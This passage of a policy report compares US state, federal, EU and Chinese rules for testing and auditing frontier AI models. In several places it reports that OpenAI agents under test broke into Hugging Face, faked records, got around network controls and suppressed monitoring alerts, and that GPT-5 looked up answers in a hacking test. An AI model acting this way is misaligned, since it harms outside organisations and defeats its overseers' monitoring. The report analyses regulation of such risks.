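All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report on its risks. They must also tell the state about serious incidents and about risks from internal use.

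Each law also affects AI development outside its own state. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of the US AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so following the strictest state's rules nationwide is usually cheaper than making a separate version. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" and has endorsed it as a way to create a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

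The most powerful provision lets the state fine a developer for not following its own framework. Under SB 53, promises that Anthropic or OpenAI once made voluntarily are now legally enforceable. A developer can still weaken its promises, but in Illinois it must publish the change and its justification within 30 days.

The drawback is that SB 315 gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague. A promise to consult external experts "where appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise of four weeks of outside testing for every model, and the law allows either. Developers must describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Their release reports must also state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

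The three laws differ in some details:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
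| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Sources disagree on when parts of the Illinois law take effect and whether New York requires an audit. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028 as the start date for Illinois's framework, audit, release reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. But the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays only the framework and the audit. WTOP News reported that New York requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent to the Illinois audit in New York or California law.

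The fines are small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that could owe it, and a developer could lose more than that by delaying a popular model for a day. The laws therefore depend heavily on embarrassment and on the attorneys general. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the fines, and private citizens cannot sue under the law.

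### The first compulsory audit

An Illinois bill requires each large developer in the state to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit its compliance. Lawmakers delayed the start from 2027. The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits.

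TechNet's objection is only partly right. An auditor who checks whether a developer ran the tests it promised is mostly establishing facts, as auditors do in any industry. The audit report must also assess whether senior safety staff have enough authority, which is much more subjective. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has yet written accepted standards for auditing frontier AI.

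The audit rules are stricter than the accord in several ways. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier safety and must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. A lead auditor signs the report, which lists any material failures to comply, the methods used and the conflicts of interest of everyone involved. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

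But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Under the old system in Gujarat, polluting plants also chose and paid their auditors, who reported false readings. The ban on payment by results would not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest," so a regulator would have to decide, for example, whether Accenture's partnership with Anthropic disqualifies it from auditing Anthropic.

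The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or taking notes. The Act mentions access to materials but not to staff, whom Chiodo considers the more important source.

State officials may learn less than the auditor does. National Law Review says that the attorney general receives the full report, but the law's text entitles state officials to a redacted copy. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so a court could presumably order the developer to hand it over. If officials could read the full report from the start, they could better judge whether the redactions protect trade secrets or hide embarrassing information.

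The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks, release reports and internal use, but not the separate section that requires developers to report incidents. An auditor could therefore certify a developer's compliance without checking whether it had reported incidents as required. Yet Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if that law requires audits of incident reporting too.

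California has considered two bills about auditors. AB 1405, as introduced, would require auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. SB 813, which OpenAI's Lehane endorsed in September, concerns designating private bodies to assess developers that volunteer. Illinois requires developers to accept an audit, but neither California bill would.

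### Would the laws cover the Hugging Face break-in?

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the Illinois Act defines in four ways. SB 53 uses much the same list:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

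Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so deception is the only part of the definition that might apply. The agents faked some commands in their records, on a small scale, and got around OpenAI's network controls. The definition excludes evaluations designed to bring out such deception, but this test was designed to measure hacking, so OpenAI probably could not rely on that exclusion. Lawyers could disagree about whether the deception "materially" raised the risk of a catastrophe.

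OpenAI announced the incident the day after discovering that its own agents were responsible, so a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference. The bigger gap is that the Act requires a developer to tell the state about an incident but not to tell the company its model attacked. In August, OpenAI proposed that developers notify any organisation whose systems a model had breached, which would close that gap.

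The deadline is counted from when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a developer that reads its logs carefully faces an earlier deadline than one that rarely checks them. Only a duty to monitor, which OpenAI also asked California to add, would remove the advantage of not checking.

The whistleblower rules have a similar limit. SB 315 protects safety staff who report a danger to the state, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but it does not mention outside evaluators. It would therefore not clearly protect an OpenAI researcher who reported a problem only to METR.

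### California takes OpenAI to court

States can also use older laws that apply to every business. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and its testing practices. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

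IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. In the second claim, the state says OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits gained through misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

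The size of that penalty depends on what counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each case counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 together for 80 cases. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, and a million misled users would make the penalty $2.5 billion for each defendant. The court orders may matter more than the penalty, because a judge could require particular safeguards.

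The nuisance claim looks harder to prove than the claim about misleading statements, because Hugging Face is one company and the state relies partly on harm that unsafe testing could do to businesses, public institutions and internet users in the future. The second claim is more conventional, since Bonta can compare what OpenAI said about its safeguards with what its own reports later showed.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

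The lawsuit has advantages over the frontier laws. A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents and its executives to testify, and Bonta did not have to show that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident. But courts are slow and act after the event, and a judge who knows little about training AI would have to decide which tests are safe enough.

Some of the strongest evidence also comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint cites its October report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer may conclude that it is safer to publish less. The best protection against this is a reporting duty that applies to every developer, so that none can gain an advantage by legally withholding information. Courts could also reduce penalties for companies that disclose promptly.

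The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies have attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. His state's financial stake makes Bonta's decision to sue more impressive, but it also suggests that a state government may not always be eager to enforce the law.

### The European Union

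Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed special duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add others. Developers must test these models (including by attacking them), reduce any serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

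The requirement for outside testing is in the code of practice for the EU AI Act, not in the Act itself. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes the testing requirement, and Meta refused to sign.

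The code requires developers to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer can skip external evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early enough and found no qualified ones, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search.

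The exception for similar models is sensible for a minor update, although the developer makes the first judgement about what is similar. The exception for failed searches is more worrying because qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer could offer terms that no reputable evaluator would accept, such as full control over the report, and then say that its search had failed. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could challenge that claim, but it would need to examine the terms offered as well as the lack of applicants.

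After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and must not take legal action against those who test them in good faith. This helps researchers who could otherwise lose their accounts or be sued for trying to break a model's safeguards.

The AI Office receives the developer's framework and a detailed report on each model, while the public gets summaries where they are needed to manage the risks. In Illinois, by contrast, the public and the regulator both receive the redacted audit. A European official can therefore know much more about a model than an American one, if the office has enough staff to read the reports.

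The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to provide access. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, about two hundred times the largest single fine under the Illinois law. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

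The EU has recently loosened its AI Act, but mostly not the duties it places on the most capable models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, to December 2027 or August 2028. The change weakened protection against the everyday harms that the American frontier laws do not cover.

### China

China requires a government check before a chatbot reaches the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. A company must assess the service's security, itself or through a third party, and file the result with its provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials also test the model. By the end of March 2025 the regulator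 had registered 346 services.

A technical standard issued in 2024 lists 31 risks that the tests are meant to detect, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

The standard requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. American and European evaluators face the same trade-off between refusing too much and too little, but few laws address it so directly.

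An official would learn little from these tests about the risks that concern American evaluators. A model could give up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, which is tolerable for rude or inaccurate text but not for working instructions to make a pathogen. The 2024 standard mentions deception, self-replication and help with weapons as long-term risks but sets no test for them. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. The filing system would not cover an agent that escaped during internal testing, as OpenAI's did, though ordinary Chinese law on hacking would still apply.

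China's regulator can withhold registration, order corrections or suspend a service. It publishes a list of registered services but not their test results. China's system shows that testing hundreds of products before release is practical, but not that such testing would work for dangerous capabilities, which take far longer to measure than refusals.

### The regimes compared

| | Who is covered | Who tests | What the public sees | What follows a failure |
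|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | The company; an outsider assesses its controls | Nothing in particular | Embarrassment, and possibly an FTC case over false claims |
| California and New York | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million | The company, which reports any outside help | Framework and a report with each new model | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
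| Illinois | As in California | The company; an outsider audits its compliance from 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union | Models presumed dangerous above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission adds | The company, plus outsiders under the code, with exceptions; the Commission if it chooses | Summaries where needed | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; orders to restrict or withdraw |
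| China | Public services that can shape opinion | The company or its contractor, then officials | List of registered services | No registration, correction orders or suspension |

A developer that sells worldwide must meet the requirements in several of these rows at once. It may be able to use evidence from its European evaluation in its Californian report, but passing China's test would hardly help with either.

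### Should federal law replace the state laws?

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law in three ways. Congress can say so explicitly, a company may find it impossible to obey both laws, or the state law may obstruct a federal purpose. As of early December 2026, Congress had not explicitly preempted state frontier AI laws, despite repeated attempts by supporters of preemption.

In November 2025, some members of Congress wanted to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose the ban, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress left it out. The White House then proposed a national framework that would preempt state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the framework as not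 enacted. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill pending in the House, would also create a uniform national standard.

The administration has meanwhile looked for ways to act without Congress. The Justice Department announced an AI task force in January 2026, following an executive order that called for legal challenges to state AI laws. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that a new task force has since taken over that group's work and will coordinate the department's civil suits on AI.

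In July the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy". Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would treat it as deceptive for a company to distort its AI's answers toward undisclosed goals. On this theory, a state law that forced such distortion would conflict with federal law. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both state and federal law. The theory fits the frontier laws especially badly, because publishing a safety framework doesn't change a chatbot's answers. A policy statement also lacks the force of a statute or regulation, so a court would probably give it little weight.

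There is still a serious case for a single national rule. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and testing it for weapons knowledge requires classified federal information. Companies can manage three similar laws, but a dozen with different deadlines for reporting incidents would make safety staff spend their time on paperwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) already describes an "emerging patchwork". Voters in Texas also have no say over California rules that in practice govern the models they use.

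The alternative is a federal minimum that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage. Its supporters can point out that Congress has passed no frontier AI law, while three states have passed theirs in under a year. Illinois was able to require an audit because it was free to go beyond California and New York. Congress will know how to write a better audit requirement if this one works, and a failure would cost a few rich companies some fees. States could also keep enforcing the law if a federal agency lost funding or interest.

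The argument for a federal minimum that states can exceed is stronger for audits, publication and whistleblower protection than for model testing. A second audit requirement would cost a large developer little, but if ten states each demanded access to unreleased weights, there would be ten more places to steal them from. Congress could reasonably take exclusive control of sensitive testing and let states add their own requirements in the other areas.

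Illinois law already requires a state agency to look for federal rules on incident reporting and audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and a developer that follows those rules counts as complying in Illinois. Federal rules would then replace the state duties without a repeal. But this only works while Illinois officials decide what is equivalent, and the clause would lose its effect if Congress preempted the whole law.

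The timing of preemption may matter as much as its scope. If Congress passed a national law in June 2027 that cancelled the state laws immediately and gave an agency 18 months to write the federal rules, California's framework duty would lapse until December 2028. Illinois's first audits, due from January 2028, would never happen. The accord would be the only safety agreement left in place for American developers during the gap, which a lawsuit against the new rules could extend. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, it would fall about fifteenfold in those 18 months.

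Congress could avoid this by letting each state duty expire only when the equivalent federal duty takes effect and an agency has the staff to enforce it. OpenAI's June blueprint partly follows this approach, since it would displace state laws once a national framework exists. Its effect depends on whether "exists" means that Congress has passed the framework or that someone is enforcing it.

Congress would also have to decide whether to displace general state laws. A clause that displaced every state law "relating to" AI models might end California's case against OpenAI, even though that case relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, which apply equally to other industries. A narrower clause that displaced only laws singling out frontier developers would still allow such cases while the federal system was being built.

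## Should public agencies or private firms do the testing?

If Congress makes developers submit their models for testing, it will have to decide who does the work. Suppose an American developer finishes a model called Larch in March and hopes to release it in May. Its staff already use Larch to write code, and early results suggest it is very good at finding software flaws. A public agency or a government-licensed private firm could test it, or an industry body could set the standards and let each member hire an auditor.

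### A public agency

Two public agencies, CAISI and UK AISI, already test models. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer would give CAISI a version of Larch with weakened safeguards, and CAISI would test it on hacking tasks with help from agencies that hold classified information. UK AISI could run its own tests at the same time. Both would tell the developer what they found, and the developer would decide what to fix and when to release the model. Neither agency can require a developer to share a model.

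UK AISI is much better equipped than CAISI. It has more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Britain gave the institute's forerunner £100 million in 2023. CAISI has an operating budget of only $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that considers this far too little. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors a bill to make CAISI permanent, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

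A test run on a small budget can make a dangerous model look safe. UK AISI warned in July that hacking test results depend on how much computing the tester pays for, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If Larch had a 1% chance of breaking into a system on each try, a tester who could afford 20 tries would have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed. An attacker who paid for 300 tries would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

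A public agency also takes orders from politicians. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI has published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, including tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro that NIST summarized. Its findings have embarrassed American companies too, for instance by showing that GPT-5 looked up answers during a hacking test. But the duties CAISI lists on its site include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. An agency with that duty has a reason to keep quiet about a flaw in Larch that European regulators would want to know about.

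### A private firm with a licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed what they call regulatory markets. The government would set a target, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private firms to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms. The firms would compete on price and on the quality of their methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any firm whose clients missed the target. Officials would need to measure results but would not need to know how to test each new model.

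Fathom, a non-profit, has turned the idea into bills. The private firms in these bills are usually called independent verification organisations, or verifiers. Axios' *Bill spotlight* describes a voluntary version, in which a company asks a verifier to certify that it meets a high standard in an area such as children's safety, and gets some protection from lawsuits in return. California's SB 813 would have set this up, but it stalled in 2025 and Fathom planned to try again. Virginia has passed a law on verifiers, but it only requires officials to study the idea, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

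The weakness of a regulatory market for frontier AI is that it relies on the government seeing bad results. Suppose a careful verifier leaves a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless one leaves a 1% chance. After ten years, the careful verifier has a 99% chance of a clean record and the careless one has 90%. The government could hardly tell them apart, and a developer would have good reason to prefer the cheaper and quicker one. Markets should work better for common harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers, enough cases will soon appear to show which verifiers missed the problem.

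### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large frontier developers to use licensed verifiers and given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Some in the industry thought it went too far, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime".

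Seven weeks later, the two sponsors introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a revised version of the parts on frontier models. Cybersecurity Dive reports the draft's revenue threshold, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains the new bill.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
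| Who must hire one | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the verifier judges | Whether the developer follows its safety framework, and whether the framework is good enough | Mainly whether the framework and safeguards are good enough; a separate yearly audit checks compliance |
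| How often it reports | Every six months | At least every six months, and within seven days if an earlier finding no longer holds |
| Money for CAISI | $300 million over three years | None in the sponsor's summary |
| Expiry | After three years | None in the sponsor's summary |

Roughly five companies would meet the higher threshold and have to hire a verifier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill. Somewhat smaller developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need the yearly audit but could hire an auditor without a licence.

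If Larch's developer were one of the five, its verifier would already be at work when the model was ready, because the Act requires ongoing assessment and covers internal use. Suppose the verifier reported on 1 April that the company's monitoring of Larch was too weak. It would send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have until 15 April to describe its fixes, and the verifier would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes were adequate. By 1 May the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If an official thought the redactions went too far, the Under Secretary could review them.

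This is a tight schedule, and sending the report to both parties at once makes it hard for the developer to soften the findings first. But the Act does not expressly require the verifier to run its own tests on Larch. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compared verification under the June draft to a crash test of the product. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could perhaps satisfy its duty by reading the developer's own test results, unless the Under Secretary's regulations required more.

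The Act might also not cover Larch at all. Like the state laws, it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, even though it would need to fall if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only after the government had licensed one with room for a client, so it would never begin if no firm qualified. Once it did begin, the developer would have up to a year to comply.

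A verifier that wrongly approved Larch would face little risk of liability in court. The Act protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone is killed or seriously injured and the plaintiff proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would risk a billion-dollar claim in return for a fee. The Under Secretary would instead have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's recommendations for adequate fixes. This exception is sensible because it rewards verifiers for recording problems. But losing a licence is a small penalty compared with the harm a catastrophe does to its victims.

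### Who backs the bill, and where it stands

Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. So does Fathom, whose main idea the bill would make federal law. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes that the bill licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Trahan's office, collects more praise, including from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Several supporters also wanted changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, asked the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing rules.

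The bill has six sponsors, three from each party, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, wanted the committee to take it up in September and, because of the Hugging Face break-in, to add rules on containing models.

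Democrats have since won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement and leave stronger state laws in force. Trahan published an outline on 19 November but had not released bill text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing.

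Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses with the old Congress, so Trahan will probably have to start again. A Democratic House could pass a stricter version, but President Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in frontier safety but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

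### An industry body

Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House accord is the closest thing the United States has to self-policing, but it has no common body. Hassabis's proposal would add one, modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

Such a body would have advantages for Larch. Its members know better than anyone how to get the best performance from a model, and they could agree on a new hacking test in weeks, without waiting for Congress. Larch's developer would run the test, its auditor would confirm that the developer had followed the standard, and the model could be released on time.

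But the companies that write the standard also have to meet it. If four members wanted 300 tries at each hacking task and the fifth wanted 20, the fifth could threaten to leave, and the others might settle for 50 to keep everyone in. Stockbrokers can't make that threat so easily, because American law requires most of them to belong to their industry's self-regulatory body, and a federal agency must approve its rules. An AI body would need the same two features to be more than a voluntary association. Congress would have to pass a law to provide them, so the body would lose much of the advantage of not having to wait for legislation.

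| | Public agency | Licensed firm | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses Larch's tests | The agency, with advice from the developer | The firm, under a plan the government has approved | The members together |
| When the checks begin | When the developer hands over a version | During internal use | When the developer calls in its auditor |
| What the public sees | Whatever the agency may publish | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Whatever the members agree to publish |
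| How the checks are most likely to fail | Too little money, or a political order | Leniency that nobody notices for years | Standards that suit the least willing member |

### Are five developers enough for a market?

In a June analysis of OpenAI's federal blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that OpenAI, like the drafters of the House bills, assumes an industry of private assessors that does not yet exist. The US government already certifies private assessors to check the security of cloud services that agencies want to buy, because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. Khan sees no such need for frontier AI, which has about five developers. Government assessors could start sooner, would not depend on fees from the companies they assess, and would be closer to the classified information that a weapons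 test requires.

Assessing five developers twice a year on five kinds of risk would require 50 assessments. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI allows about 500 working days for one subject, so 50 assessments at that depth would take roughly 25,000 working days a year, the work of about 114 people. UK AISI already has a technical staff of roughly that size, though it spends much of its time on research. Testing on this scale is far beyond CAISI's present budget, but a government could easily afford it.

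Pay is the most serious objection to public testing. If each of the 114 evaluators cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $57 million, which the June draft's $100 million would have covered. If the agency had to pay $1 million each to compete with the developers, the total would be $114 million. Khan notes that the fast hiring rules OpenAI recommends would help an agency recruit quickly but would not close the pay gap. Private verifiers could charge developers what the work costs, and might attract people who would never take a government salary. But the non-profits that do most of this work today have managed without matching the developers' pay, and a public agency can offer staff access to secret information that no private employer has.

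Khan also expects running the tests to be fairly cheap compared with hiring staff. UK AISI's warning about low-budget hacking tests suggests this is too optimistic, at least for models that keep doing better as the tester spends more.

The risk of delay is a weaker objection to public testing than it first appears. An overloaded agency might hold up Larch for months or, under OpenAI's blueprint, miss its deadline, and the model could then be released untested. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a short extension instead of automatic permission. A private market would also take longer to start. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in July 2027 and officials wrote the licensing rules within the 180 days allowed. If the first verifier got its licence in April 2028, a developer could wait until April 2029 to hire one. CAISI is already testing models, so more money could have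 an effect within months.

Political pressure is a good reason to worry about a public agency, but licensed firms would face it too. The Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, would decide which firms keep their licences, and a firm that annoyed the government could lose its whole business. Whether results must be published matters more than who employs the testers. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish the verifier's report even if the administration disliked it. Congress could apply the same rule to an agency's findings, which would make it illegal for an official to suppress them.

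Khan accepts that the volume of testing could eventually outweigh the case for public assessors. Developers now release models more often, use them internally for longer, and change them after release. If each of the five developers had six models or major updates a year that needed checking for all five risks, there would be 150 assessments a year instead of 50. At the same depth, that would take about 340 people. Khan therefore thinks a mix of public and private assessors would be reasonable later, but that anyone who wants to start with private ones should explain why.

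### Starting public and handing over gradually

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that opposed the June draft's limits on state laws, has proposed a mixture of public and private testing. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have government examiners do all the testing at first, because no healthy market of verifiers exists. Private firms would come in later, one kind of risk at a time, and only after an official had certified that there were enough of them.

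The handover has three phases:

- The government examines every covered developer itself.
- For each kind of risk, the government and a licensed verifier both examine the developer, which chooses the verifier.
- Two licensed verifiers examine the developer, one of its own choice and one assigned by the government.

The government would still do some of the examinations in every phase, so that its staff kept their skills and could repeat a verifier's work. A verifier could judge whether Larch's developer had followed its safety framework, but only the government could ever judge whether the framework was good enough. The FRONTIER Act would give that harder question to private verifiers, subject to minimum requirements that the government writes.

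Using two verifiers gives some protection against a lenient one. Suppose the developer's chosen verifier would miss a serious flaw in Larch half the time, and the assigned verifier would miss it one time in five. If they worked independently, both would miss it 10% of the time. ARI would also treat a large difference between their reports as a reason to investigate, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its licence. ARI would reduce the verifiers' protection from lawsuits as the government came to rely on them. Fees would pass through a public fund, as they did in Gujarat.

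The plan depends on its first phase, which needs an agency several times the size of CAISI. If Congress required the examinations without funding them, they would be superficial, and the companies would have a strong argument for moving to private verifiers early. ARI tries to prevent an early handover by setting the criteria in advance, but the official who applies them would still face lobbying from developers who want to choose their examiner. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would give Congress a reason to review the results but also let opponents end the system by blocking renewal.

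ARI's approach is the best suited to uncertainty about whether a private market will develop. If good verifiers never appear, the government keeps testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, the five largest developers would still face yearly compliance audits in that case, but nobody outside the companies would have a standing duty to judge whether their frameworks were adequate.

### Who writes the tests?

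Two examiners offer little extra protection if both use the same flawed test. In the earlier example, two verifiers who relied on a method that Larch's developer had designed might both miss the same flaw, and the chance of missing it could stay at 20% or rise to 50%. Khan considers control of the measurements the "most durable point of leverage" in OpenAI's blueprint, more lasting than the law itself. The blueprint tells CAISI to write the methods for measuring recursive self-improvement together with the developers, who would also supply the measurements, so a public agency could end up endorsing a test that the industry had largely designed.

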